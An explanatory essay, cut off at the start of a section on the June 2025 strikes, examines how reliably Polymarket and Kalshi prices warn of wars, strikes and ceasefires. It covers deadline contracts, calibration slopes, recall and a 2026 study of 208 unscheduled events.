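# How reliable prediction markets are on the timing of wars, strikes and sudden crises

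## How a bet on the date of an event works

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. The usual contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Most trading is on sport, elections and financial prices, but since 2025 people have also staked large sums on whether a strike, a raid or a ceasefire will come by a given date. Journalists and military analysts have begun to treat the prices of these bets as early warnings. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a study of every trade on the exchange Polymarket up to September 2026, gives two examples. Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, announced in January 2026 that it would display Polymarket odds, and the US Army's intelligence bulletin published an article proposing them as leading indicators of security threats.

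Nearly all bets on when a war, strike or sudden crisis will happen are deadline contracts, which pay one dollar if a stated event happens by a stated date and nothing otherwise. A week before the deadline, a Polymarket contract on a US strike on Iran by 28 February 2026 cost 20 cents. The strike came on 28 February, so people who had bought at that price made 80 cents per contract.

Each Polymarket contract has a Yes share and a No share. One USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar, always buys one of each, and the winning share pays one USDC at the end. So when one trader offers 20 cents for Yes and another offers 80 cents for No, the exchange uses their combined dollar to create a new pair of shares. Traders set the price by what they will accept, without a bookmaker, and it changes throughout the day.

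Settlement, which the platforms call resolution, is the decision on which side wins. On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome under the contract's written rule to UMA, a dispute system that runs on a blockchain (a public shared ledger). If another participant objects in time, holders of UMA's tokens vote on the outcome.

The same kind of ledger records the price, size and account addresses of every Polymarket trade, so anyone can see each bet but not who placed it, and one person can hold several accounts. Polymarket's main exchange operates offshore. In 2022 the US regulator of such contracts, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), fined Polymarket and required it to bar people in the United States. Users can get around the bar with a private network connection and a cryptocurrency wallet, according to Lazarus's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Ultimate Price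 of Prediction Markets*. Polymarket's American rival, Kalshi, operates under CFTC rules that prevent it from listing war contracts. A quoted market price for a military strike is therefore nearly always a Polymarket price, set by traders whom nobody can readily identify.

### Reading the price as a probability

Suppose a Yes share costs 20 cents. A trader who thinks the event has a 30% chance values the share at 30 cents on average, so they buy, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 10% sells, which pushes it down. The price at which buying and selling balance is read as the chance of the event, called the implied probability, so 20 cents means 20%.

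A contract's price exactly equals traders' estimate of the event's probability only if they are indifferent to risk and lose nothing by waiting for the payout. A cautious trader wants a discount before buying a gamble, while a shipping firm that would lose money in a war might pay 25 cents for a 20% chance of a dollar, because the dollar would arrive when the firm needed it. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) treats the price as the expected payout, discounted more heavily the longer the time to settlement. At an interest rate of 4%, a dollar that is certain to arrive in a year is worth 96 cents today, so a contract on a sure thing trades below a dollar and rises as settlement approaches, even if nobody changes their mind. Over a week, the same interest comes to less than a tenth of a cent, so this mainly affects contracts with distant deadlines.

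A reliable price also requires enough trading. Liquidity is how much people can trade without moving the price much. In a thin market, which has little liquidity, a wrong price may persist because traders would earn too little by correcting it. In *The Rise of Geopolitical Prediction Markets* (2025), Froman judged most markets other than election markets to be thinly traded and advised "a hefty margin of error" on geopolitical odds.

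Disagreement among traders makes a market price harder to interpret. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004), the economist Charles Manski considers traders who are indifferent to risk and stake their whole budget on whichever side looks underpriced. At a price of 75 cents, a Yes share costs three times as much as a No share. Yes and No shares come in equal numbers, so three times as much money must be staked on Yes. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, 75% of traders must think the chance is above 75%, but we cannot tell from the price how far above. Manski proved that at a price of *p*, the average belief can lie anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*², or from about 56% to about 94% at 75 cents.

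Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that people bet more cautiously than that. A mildly cautious trader stakes more the further the price is from the trader's own estimate, but rarely stakes everything. Under one standard model of caution (logarithmic utility, in which a given percentage loss hurts a rich person and a poor one equally), the number of shares each trader wants is proportional to that gap. The price then exactly equals the average belief, or an average weighted by wealth if richer traders hold different views. Under other degrees of caution the price can differ from the average belief, but typically by no more than one percentage point when traders' estimates spread over about ten points.

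The reply is convincing for an election contract priced at 55 cents, but less so for contracts on strikes. The error grows as the price approaches 0 or 100 cents and as traders' opinions spread further apart, and a contract on a strike this week often trades at a few cents among people who disagree sharply. An error of one cent is a third of the price of a 3-cent contract, compared with less than 2% of the price of a 55-cent one.

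*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gave a blunter answer. It said the claim was that the price predicts the event well, perhaps better than anything else, and Manski had not shown that another method does better. Nobody, it said, had claimed that the price was the average belief. That is fair, and it means the question should be settled by evidence on how often events priced at 20% happen.

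### Why the price falls when nothing happens

A deadline contract has a property that a contract on an election winner lacks. It loses value on every quiet day.

A contract that pays $1 if an event happens by a deadline loses value each day the event doesn't happen, even if the daily risk stays the same. Suppose the hazard rate, the chance that the event happens on a given day if it has not happened yet, is always 1%. The chance of getting through one day without the event is 0.99, and the chance of getting through *n* days is 0.99ⁿ, so the contract's fair price in dollars is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 60 cents with 90 days left, 26 cents with 30 days left, 7 cents with 7 days left and one cent on the last day.

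With 30 days left, the holder loses about three quarters of a cent on a day without the event and gains about 74 cents if it happens. At daily odds of 99 to 1 against the event, the expected loss and gain cancel out, so the gradual fall in price is a fair cost of holding the contract.

A contract can fall from 26 cents to 7 over three weeks without any change in traders' estimate of the daily risk, so the fall does not necessarily mean they think the crisis is easing. A price that holds steady as the deadline nears is a sign of growing alarm. If the contract still costs 26 cents with a week to go, the implied hazard rate has risen from 1% a day to about 4%.

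Researchers who look for suspicious trading have to allow for the same decay in price when no news arrives. *ForesightFlow* (2026) models it with a constant hazard rate fitted to similar past markets, and describes this model as a deliberately weak baseline. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) lets the rate vary with time and subtracts the expected decay from the observed price, so that only the remaining movement can count as a possible sign that somebody had inside information.

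Real hazard rates vary over time, and market prices can show how. Polymarket often lists the same question with many deadlines, which together form a deadline ladder. The ladder for a US strike on Iran had 63 deadlines between 11 January and 31 December 2026. A strike by the end of February is also a strike by the end of December, so a contract with a later deadline should never cost less than one with an earlier deadline. The price differences between deadlines show when traders expect the event. Fan and colleagues report three prices from that ladder on 21 February: 20 cents for 28 February, 63 cents for 31 March and 75 cents for 31 December. If the hazard rate is constant within each stretch, these prices imply the following rates.

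| Period | Chance that the strike falls in it | Implied hazard rate per day |
|---|---|---|
| 21 to 28 February | 20% | about 3% |
| March | 43% | about 2.5% |
| April to December | 12% | about 0.1% |
| No strike in 2026 | 25% | |

Together, the February and December contracts implied that most of the danger lay in the next five or six weeks, with no particular day standing out. On its own, the February contract looked reassuring, while the December contract made the event look almost certain.

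### From Saddam Hussein to Khamenei

Bets on the date of a war predate Polymarket. In September 2002 TradeSports, a betting exchange in Ireland, opened contracts that paid $10 if Saddam Hussein was no longer leader of Iraq by a given date. The main deadlines were December 2002, March 2003 and June 2003. *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?* (Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2003) treated each price as the probability of war before that date. It used the contracts to estimate that a war would add about $10 to the price of a barrel of oil and take about 15% off US shares.

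Their checks on the prices were sensible for the time. Price changes followed no pattern that a trader could easily exploit, and the June contract had a correlation of 0.88 with the "Saddameter", a *Slate* columnist's running estimate of the odds of invasion. The columnist did not know that the betting existed. But the data stop on 6 February 2003, six weeks before the invasion, so the prices were shown to agree with expert opinion and news but could not yet be compared with the outcome. The prices of the three contracts also moved together until each contract neared its deadline, when its price diverged from the others. By the end the authors thought the March price reflected the chance of delay as well as the chance of war, and left it out of one of their estimates.

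The contract covered Saddam Hussein's removal from power by the end of March 2003. The invasion began on 20 March, but Hussein did not lose Baghdad until 9 April, so the war started before the deadline and his removal came after it.

At the same time, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was funding the Policy Analysis Market, where traders would have forecast the military activity, political instability and economic growth of eight Middle Eastern nations for each quarter of a year. Hanson, one of its designers, writes in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* that the plan was to start small on 1 September 2003, with a hundred testers who would each have $100 of the project's money and make individual bets of a few tens of dollars. The sample topics on the market's website included the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. On 28 July two senators,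 Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced the project at a press conference, and the government cancelled it the next day (Meirowitz and Tucker, 2004, *Learning from Terrorism Markets*). Hanson maintains that the senators were wrong and that nobody had planned bets on individual terrorist attacks.

DARPA's notice *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003) raised the questions of whether adversaries could manipulate such a market and whether people would keep trading if the authorities used the prices to prevent the events they were betting on. Both questions are still relevant, but the project didn't answer them because the market never opened. Its quarterly forecasts would have given little information about the day of an attack anyway.

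The revival came from private firms. In 2025 Froman estimated that people had bet tens of millions of dollars on geopolitical questions so far that year, compared with well over $1 billion on the 2024 presidential election. Betting rose sharply when the war with Iran began. *Geopolitics Bets Hit a Record as Iran War Escalates* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by ThinkAdvisor, reports that people bet $425.4 million on geopolitics on Polymarket in the week ending 1 March 2026, up from $163.9 million the week before. Geopolitics made up 18% of all betting on the site that week, and nine of the ten busiest geopolitical contracts concerned Iran. The largest, on whether Ayatollah Ali Khamenei would cease to be supreme leader by 28 February, drew $84 million that week. By comparison, the three contracts on Hussein drew about $163,000 in four and a half months.

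Interest lasted at least into the spring. Fortune (2026) counted nearly 100,000 bets on 8 April in one market on whether President Trump would send troops into Iran.

The industry's current totals are far larger but are a poor guide to betting on war. Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings*, gives about $142 billion for Kalshi in the third quarter of 2026, nearly half of it in parlays, which are bets that several things will all happen. Polymarket's separate US platform traded about $14.8 billion in October, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026). The November midterms are a better comparison. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, counts $2.7 billion across both exchanges over the whole run of the election. Geopolitical betting in the single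 week that ended on 1 March, mostly on Iran, came to about a sixth of that, though the two counts may not measure volume in quite the same way.

### Events without a date

A short-fuse event is an unscheduled event that becomes public with days or hours of notice at most. Examples include the strike on Iran, the US raid that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, and most ceasefires. Fan and colleagues collected 208 unscheduled events of this broad kind from Polymarket's conflict contracts. Their list also includes talks and telephone calls between leaders, which fit the definition less well because governments often announce them beforehand.

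Elections and central-bank meetings have scheduled dates, so traders only have to predict the result. Polls and speeches give them public evidence about it for months beforehand. A contract on who wins an election does not lose value just because a day passes without news, since traders already expect the election to take place.

How well outsiders can predict a decision depends on what the people making it want the public to know, as well as on how many of them there are. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), a study by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective (ACDC), puts central-bank decisions in the same high-risk group as military ones, since a handful of people settle the outcome in both cases. But a central bank usually wants to avoid surprising anyone, so it hints at its decision in advance. A government about to launch a raid needs surprise, and one with no such plan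 may threaten a raid anyway. The political scientist Erik Gartzke, whose work Fan and colleagues cite, argues that this mixture of private information and bluff makes the start of a war unpredictable in principle.

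## Accuracy, calibration and recall

Published figures suggest that Polymarket's traders do well at nearly everything, but if Gartzke is right that nobody can predict the start of a war even in principle, they should do badly when they bet on wars. Polymarket put its accuracy one month before settlement at 90.4% in a March 2025 blog post, *How Accurate is Polymarket?*, as Fan and colleagues report. A dashboard by the data scientist Alex McCullough gives 90% a month ahead and 94% four hours ahead, according to CoinDesk's *Polymarket is 90% Accurate in Predicting World Events* (2025).

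Some security writers have concluded that prediction market prices belong in intelligence work. *The Market Knows Best* (2025), by Stephen and Raymond Ferris in the US Army's *Military Intelligence Professional Bulletin*, advocated adding Polymarket data to national security threat assessments, according to The Preamble's *A Casino for Military Intelligence*. The Atlas Institute (2026) relied on an advertised accuracy of 91.1% a month out to conclude that Polymarket can supply "highly probable odds of event outcomes up to a month in advance". Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Precision-Guided Predictions* likens the market to a sensor for indications and warning, the intelligence practice of watching for signs such as troop movements or diplomatic evacuations. The idea that prices combine information scattered among many people comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek.

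A market price can be the best available predictor of an event and still give no warning, just as the best prediction for a coin toss is 50%. This is true even in a truly efficient market, where, according to Wolfers and Zitzewitz's *Prediction Markets* (2004), "the market price will be the best predictor of the event".

Put together, the case for reading prices as warnings has four steps:

1. Polymarket's prices are accurate about nine times in ten.
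2. Readers can therefore treat a price as the probability of the event.
3. A high price on a strike is therefore a warning.
4. A low price on a strike is a reason not to worry.

### What the 90% figure counts

Polymarket counts a market as correct if its price was on the side of 50% that matched the outcome. When the event happens, a contract at 51 cents is as correct as one at 99 cents. If 100 contracts all cost 60 cents and all 100 events happen, accuracy is 100%, even though anyone who read the prices as probabilities would have expected only 60 of the events to happen. High accuracy therefore cannot show that prices are probabilities. Showing that requires evidence of calibration, which means that events priced at 60% happen 60% of the time.

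Accuracy is also easy to achieve when most of the events never happen. Fan and colleagues found that 74% of the Yes/No markets settled on Polymarket by September 2026 ended in No, so a forecaster who always answered No would have been right 74% of the time.

Suppose 260 of 1,000 such markets end in Yes. An accuracy of 90.4% means 96 errors, but it doesn't show how many are missed events and how many are false alarms. In a missed event, the price was below 50% and the event happened. In a false alarm, the price was at least 50% and the event didn't happen. The table counts a price of at least 50% as a warning. Recall is the share of events that happened for which there was a warning, and precision is the share of warnings that were followed by the event.

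| Where the 96 errors fall | Missed events | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on events that happened | 96 | 0 | 63% | 100% |
| Half on each | 48 | 48 | 82% | 82% |
| All on events that did not happen | 0 | 96 | 100% | 73% |

Polymarket's figure is from March 2025 and the 74% covers markets settled up to September 2026, so the calculation only illustrates the range. In that calculation, following the prices produces 96 errors in 1,000 markets, compared with 260 for always answering No.

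For a strike in the coming week, the base rate is far more lopsided than 74%. Fan and colleagues examined 282 deadline ladders on conflicts day by day, and the event followed within seven days in 494 of 12,573 cases (3.9%). Always predicting "not this week" would have been right 96% of the time but missed every event.

McCullough saw a version of this problem in the dashboard's figures. In an interview, McCullough told Polymarket's blog that distant markets look more accurate because they include so many plainly unlikely outcomes, such as Gavin Newsom winning the last presidential election. ForkLog's *Polymarket's Prediction Accuracy Rated at 94% by Expert* reports another finding from that interview, that traders tend to overestimate the chance of an event by a point or two.

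Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* (2025) bases its favourable case on the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. Lower is better, so a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The Brier score is a better statistic than accuracy because it gives a forecaster credit for being at 95% rather than 55% when the event happens. Polymarket scored 0.0581 over about 90,000 predictions made twelve hours ahead. The post compares this with 0.18 to 0.22 for sports betting lines and 0.05 to 0.12 for a good twelve-hour forecast of rain.

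Those comparisons are weaker than they look, because the Brier score depends on how hard the questions are. A perfectly priced match between equal teams scores 0.25, and no forecaster can improve on that without knowing something about the game that others don't. For events that happen 3.9% of the time, a constant forecast of 3.9% scores 0.038, which beats Polymarket's overall score of 0.058 but gives no warning of any particular event. The overall score is impressive against all Yes/No markets on the platform, where a constant forecast of 26% would score 0.19, but an intelligence analyst can't judge from it how accurate the prices are on strikes.

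### Missing events without making a mistake

Critics of prediction markets can misuse recall as badly as promoters misuse accuracy. Suppose a market prices ten possible strikes at 30% each, and three of them happen. The prices are perfectly calibrated, but recall at a 50% threshold is zero because no price reached 50%. The zero recall is therefore not evidence that the market mispriced the strikes.

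Suppose a perfectly calibrated market prices 10 events at 90% and 90 events at 10%. Nine events in each group happen, 18 in total. The market was on the right side of 50% for 90 of the 100 events, about the accuracy Polymarket advertises, but it gave only a 10% chance to half of the events that happened. This is why Fan and colleagues' finding that prices had reached 50% one day ahead for only 56% of unscheduled geopolitical events doesn't prove that anyone mispriced them.

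Recall measures how often market prices would have provided a warning before the events that happened, which is what matters to someone who needs advance notice. It can't show whether a price of 10 cents was too low, because it leaves out the contracts at that price on events that never happened.

The answer depends on the threshold. A shipping company that pays $100,000 to reroute a tanker, and would lose $2 million if a strike caught it in port, should reroute whenever the chance is above 5%. For that company, all ten strikes priced at 30% came with a useful warning, so recall was 100% and precision was 30%. Newspapers tend to use a threshold of 50%. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a hypothetical in which the price of an Israeli strike jumps from 25% to 60% and the financial press then announces that "markets now expect war". The jump matters, but the shipping company should already have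 rerouted its tanker when the price was 25%.

A low price can still be a reason to worry. If the 20-cent price for a US strike on Iran by 28 February was calibrated, it meant a one-in-five chance of a strike within a week, which would be alarming in almost any week.

Recall for a war depends partly on which deadlines the exchange chose to list, which is another weakness of the measure. Of the full set of Iran contracts, 25 were still trading on 21 February. The 7 with deadlines before the strike later settled No, and all 7 were below 50%. The other 18 settled Yes, but only 8 of those were above 50%. Counting each contract separately, accuracy was 60%, precision 100% and recall 44%. If Polymarket had also listed ten more contracts with deadlines late in the year, all trading around 75 cents like the December one, recall would have risen to 64% with no change in traders' views.

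A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. Someone who put 26% on every Yes/No market on Polymarket, whatever its subject, would be perfectly calibrated overall, because that is the share that resolves Yes. But those forecasts wouldn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. A useful forecaster is calibrated and also gives high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to the rest. The Brier score rewards both qualities, so it is a fair summary of a forecaster but a poor guide to which quality is missing.

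### What a 70-cent contract is worth

A direct test of whether readers can treat a price as a probability is to collect all the trades at a given price, such as 70 cents, and count how often the event happened. Le (2026) did this in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* with 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le then fitted curves relating price to frequency, separately for each subject and for each length of time left until settlement.

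The curve works on odds. The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of its odds, and Le fits

logit(true frequency) = *a* + *b* · logit(price).

If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, prices match how often events happen. The intercept *a* measures any overall bias towards Yes or No, such as the point or two of overestimation that McCullough noticed. When the slope *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so events priced at 70 cents happen more than 70% of the time and events priced at 30 cents happen less than 30% of the time. When *b* is below 1, prices are too extreme.

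Prices that are too close to 50% are an example of the favourite-longshot bias, in which gamblers overpay for outsiders and underpay for favourites. Researchers have found this pattern at racetracks since the 1940s. These are Le's slopes for Kalshi at five of the nine times before settlement that Le measured.

| Subject | Last hour | 12 to 24 hours | 2 days to a week | A week to a month | Over a month |
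|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

A political contract priced at 70 cents a week before settlement has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. If the intercept is zero, the correction raises those odds to the power of the slope, 1.83, giving odds of 4.71 and a probability of 82.5%, which Le rounds to 83%. Le also fitted a curve with no assumed shape and got a similar answer. Political contracts at 75 cents paid out 89% of the time, compared with 69% for weather contracts at the same price. On Polymarket, the average political slope was lower, at 1.45, which corrects a 70-cent price to about 77%.

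In most subjects the bias grows with distance from settlement, and Le notes that Page and Clemen found the same in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (2013). Longshots may stay overpriced because traders have to wait for their payout. If a contract worth 1 cent trades at 3, buying No at 97 cents brings an expected gain of about 2%, which is excellent over a week but too little over a year, so traders leave the price at 3.

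That explanation can't account for politics, where the slope is 1.48 with less than a day to go. Le suggests that political traders hold strong and opposing convictions, and that heavy betting on both sides keeps prices near the middle. Fees don't explain the high political slope, since Kalshi's average about 1.2 to 1.3 cents per contract in every subject. On Kalshi, the slope is 1.19 for single-contract political trades and 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts, so large trades were less well calibrated than small ones. On Polymarket, that gap was smaller and was no longer statistically significant once Le allowed for trades in the same market being related.

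Kalshi prefers to be judged on calibration, and its research arm published a calibration study by Nicole Kagan and Rubens Baiocchi in 2026. Its spokesman, Such, told DL News that by this measure Kalshi is "almost perfectly accurate". Le's figures support this for most of what people trade there. Across ten price bands, the average gap between the price and how often the event happened was 0.8 percentage points for sport and 0.7 for cryptocurrency, but 11.7 for politics. Two thirds of the Kalshi trades in Le's data were on sport, so a single figure for the whole exchange would mostly reflect football and basketball. Clinton, who co-wrote the paper Such was responding to, replied that accuracy hadn't really been its point.

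Politics also had the best Brier score of Le's six subjects, 0.119 against 0.185 for sport. Its prices were the worst calibrated, but they best separated the events that happened from those that didn't. They are therefore useful for judging which of two political events is likelier, but calibration matters more to a reader who wants to know whether the chance is 10% or 20%.

### From elections to airstrikes

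It is unclear whether these calibration findings apply to strikes. The political slope is the obvious one to try, and it implies a large correction. A slope of 1.83 lowers the Iran contract's 20-cent price to a 7% chance, while Polymarket's average political slope lowers it to 12%. Both corrections imply that the market overestimated the chance of a strike that came a week later. One event can't settle whether the correction was wrong, because events with a 7% chance do sometimes happen. But a warning officer would want to know whether it holds for strikes before marking down every conflict price by a third or more.

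Le's politics category consists of elections, Electoral College outcomes and government policy. Kalshi, the source of the detailed slopes, can't list war contracts. Le sorted Polymarket's contracts by patterns in their titles and gave no separate slope for conflict. The data end on 31 December 2025, three days before the raid on Maduro and two months before the strike on Iran.

The strongest evidence that political prices are accurate also comes from elections. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared prices with poll-based models over the last month of the 2024 campaign. For the national race, Kalshi and three other betting markets without tight stake limits had lower, and therefore better, Brier scores than the three leading models (0.166 to 0.185, against 0.241 to 0.252). Kalshi also beat the models that published forecasts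 for the seven battleground states and for nineteen Senate races, but it lost in 24 House districts where people had staked less than $250,000 in total.

The national result is less decisive than the gap suggests. A forecaster who gave Donald Trump a 57% to 59% chance of winning for a month would have scored 0.166 to 0.185, while the models stayed near 50%. Trump won, so forecasters who favoured him scored better, but one election can't show whether they had insight or were lucky. The same problem affects the political slope. Electoral College contracts have some of the steepest slopes in Le's data, from 1.53 to 2.87, and a single election night settles many of them. If the favourites do well that night, many contracts look underpriced at once.

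The large amount of public evidence about elections also matters. The Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Polymarket Calibration Analysis Across 4 Domains*, a student analysis, found that basketball was the best calibrated of four subjects and attributed this to public information on injuries, line-ups and outside betting odds. An analysis published by Australia's Lowy Institute objects that people trust odds on cards and dice because they know the frequencies, and that intelligence questions have no known frequencies. Taken strictly, this would also rule out weather forecasting, which began without known frequencies and acquired them by recording how forecasts turned out. The objection is a reason to measure the markets' accuracy on strikes directly instead of inferring it from their accuracy on elections.

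Among Le's political contracts, the closest match to a military decision is probably the group on what the Trump administration would do, because one president or a small staff decides those outcomes, often without notice. The calibration slopes for these contracts ranged from 0.54 to 1.64 depending on the time left until settlement. Prices were too close to 50% at some points and too far from it at others, so no single correction would work even within this group.

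Weather may be a better comparison for crises than politics. The weather contracts Le studied settled Yes only 24% of the time, the lowest rate of the six subjects on Kalshi, and traders react to alarming forecasts in the last two days. Le thinks they overreact, which would explain slopes below 1 close to settlement. Crises produce similar warnings, such as troop movements, evacuated embassies and threats on social media. If traders overreact to those too, prices on strikes will overshoot in the last days, and applying the correction for political contracts would increase the error.

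Secret information can leave contracts on unlikely events underpriced. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that 52% of longshot bets on military and defence markets won, which suggests that at least some longshot contracts on strikes were priced too low. Elections involve far less secret information, because nobody knows the result beforehand.

Repeating Le's count on conflict contracts alone, including events that never happened, would settle the matter, but there may not yet be enough wars to do it well. The number of trades overstates the evidence because many trades concern the same event. Le's 4.9 million political trades on Kalshi came from about 850 separate events, and allowing for that made the margins of error roughly fifty times larger. Roughly half of the variation in the calibration slopes was noise, though political prices were still too close to 50%. Conflict contracts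 cover even fewer independent cases. Fan and colleagues' full set of 338 deadline ladders came from 45 storylines, such as the confrontation between the United States and Iran. If each storyline supplied one independent contract correctly priced at 20 cents, about nine of the 45 events should happen, but chance could easily make it four or fourteen, which would look like a true frequency of 9% or 31%.

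## How early prices moved before events were reported

Fan and colleagues measured conflict contracts directly. For each unscheduled event that Polymarket had a contract on, they found when the public first learned of it and looked up the price at fixed times before then. The advance notice is the time between the price moving towards an event and the first public report of it. The study covers only events that happened, so it measures recall.

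### From 3,686 markets to 208 events

The study started with 3,686 markets on geopolitical conflicts and kept those that settled Yes and could be settled by a single report, such as news of a strike. That left 751 markets covering 509 events, since one strike often settles several contracts. Keeping only onsets and turning points, where the timing matters to the hour, left 296 events. Another 40 were dropped as the wrong kind of event: 16 concerned domestic politics or courts, 7 depended on maps of territorial control, and the rest were mostly official statements, elections and scheduled events. The remaining 256 events still had to be dated.

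Counting back from the date a contract settled, which Polymarket records, can be badly misleading. One contract asked whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April 2026, and a covert entry on 3 April to rescue an F-15E crew counted. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026), the price was 33.5 cents a minute before the entry. The contract settled on 8 April, and an hour before that the price had collapsed because traders believed the event would not happen. The price an hour before settlement therefore implied almost no chance of an event that had been priced at about one in three just before it happened.

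Fan and colleagues dated each event by the first public report on the Web that met the contract's written rule. They used an AI agent, Composer 2.5, which comes with the code editor Cursor, to search for these reports. They gave it a short description of the event, a rough date and the rule of each contract. The agent could use only pages it had opened, and had to distinguish when something happened from when it was reported. If a news agency quoted a minister, the agent had to look for the minister's original post or statement, in Hebrew, Arabic or Persian if necessary. A report that missiles had been launched did not count for a contract that required them to enter Israeli airspace.

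The agent searched for each event twice, independently, and the two answers were within five minutes of each other only about half the time. When they disagreed, a third search received both answers and either chose between them or found an earlier report. The first 200 events were checked by hand. The final set of 208 events excludes 47 whose times still differed by more than six hours or clashed with the market's own record, for example because the time came before the first trade. It also excludes one contract that asked whether something would *not* happen.

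The comparison group was 51 interest-rate decisions by five central banks, including the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank, from May 2024 to September 2026.

### Half of the events, a day ahead

For each event, the study followed the contract with the largest trading volume among those that the event settled Yes. It counted a warning if that contract's price was at least 50 cents.

Seven days before the first report, 43% of the events whose contract was trading passed that test. The share was 56% one day before (109 of 193 events), 64% six hours before and 78% one minute before. For central bank rate decisions, it was 98% a week ahead and 100% a day ahead. With 193 events, chance could move the 56% by about seven points either way, and by more if events in the same war tend to have similar results, but that is far too little to explain the gap with the rate decisions.

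The weekly figure overstates how often prices gave early warning, because it covers only 132 of the 208 events. For the other 76, the contract in the study opened less than a week ahead, though a smaller contract may have been trading earlier for some of them. If none was, an analyst who checked Polymarket a week ahead would have found a price of at least 50% for about 57 of the 208 events, or 27%. The study also excludes events for which Polymarket never opened a contract, so its prices could not have warned anyone of them.

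Averages also hide a large difference between kinds of event. One day ahead, the median price was:

| Kind of event | Number of events | Median price one day before |
|---|---|---|
| Talks, meetings and calls | 61 | 97 cents |
| Sanctions and diplomatic measures | 18 | 76 cents |
| Military strikes | 49 | 32 cents |
| Ceasefires | 22 | 32 cents |

Talks make up well over a quarter of all the events, and governments often announce them or hint at them, so they raise the overall share of 56%. For strikes alone the share must be below half, since the median price was 32 cents. In a regression that allowed for the deadline, the age of the contract and the volume traded, contracts on talks were still priced 37 cents higher than contracts on strikes, with a 95% interval of 24 to 48 cents. Strikes' shorter deadlines therefore don't fully explain the difference. Heavier trading was not associated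 with earlier warning.

A price of 32 cents the day before a strike is still informative. Someone who acted when the price reached 30 cents would have had a day's warning of roughly half the strikes, but this sample doesn't show how often the price reached that level and no strike followed.

### The deadline does much of the work

A contract's price the day before an event depends heavily on how long the contract still has to run. Across 312 contracts on these events, the median price a day ahead was 10 cents when the deadline fell within a day after the event and 78 cents when it fell 90 or more days after.

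Contracts with later deadlines typically had higher prices even for the same event, so the difference is not only that events with distant deadlines were easier to foresee. Among the 72 events that had at least two deadlines trading the day before, the median price was 43 cents for the nearest deadline, typically two days after the event, and 72 cents for the farthest, typically about five weeks after it. The same event can therefore look missed or expected depending on which contract is used.

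One weakness of the headline figure is that it depends on the choice of contract. Following the one with the largest volume is reasonable, but other rules would give other answers, and the two medians lie on opposite sides of 50%. A week before the strike on Iran in February 2026, the contract for the end of February cost 20 cents and the one for the end of March 63 cents, so the choice between them decides whether the strike counts as a miss or a success. The rule also needs hindsight, because a reader looking at the site beforehand doesn't know which contracts will settle Yes and also sees those with earlier deadlines.

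Prices on those earlier contracts sometimes signaled an event too soon. The authors found 180 contracts that had expired without the event in the 90 days before it happened. Of these, 35 had closed at 50 cents or more on at least one day, meaning traders gave at least even odds to a deadline that then passed without the event. Those 35 contracts belonged to 21 of the 57 events.

### How good are the dates?

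The agent's dates were consistent with how Polymarket settled 345 of 351 markets. This is a test of the dates because a contract pays only if its event came before the deadline.

That test can't catch an error of a few hours, and the authors say their dates are precise only to hours. They also worked out another time for each event from prices alone, the point when a contract first reached 95 cents and never again fell below 90. The typical difference between the two times was two minutes. But in 157 of 353 markets, the price settled near a dollar before the first report the agent found, by a median of three hours. Either some traders were very sure of things nobody had yet reported, or the agent missed an earlier report, which seems more likely in most cases. A search may find no trace of a deleted Telegram post or a live television broadcast. Some signs also become public before any report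 meets the rule, such as explosions in a city before anyone has said who caused them.

If missed reports are the explanation, some of the late rise to 78% came from traders reading the news. The paper's robustness check suggests this. Among the 126 events whose searches agreed within six minutes, the share rose from 67% six hours ahead to 75% one minute ahead, a gain of 8 points, compared with 14 in the full sample. The day-ahead share for these events was 61%, slightly higher than in the full sample. The finding that Polymarket gave a day's warning of little more than half the events is therefore fairly solid, but the size of the last-minute rise is less certain. All of these results come from one platform, and nobody has repeated the analysis on another.

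### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran early on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites on 21 June. Polymarket had contracts on both attacks, and writers have cited both cases as successes for prediction markets.

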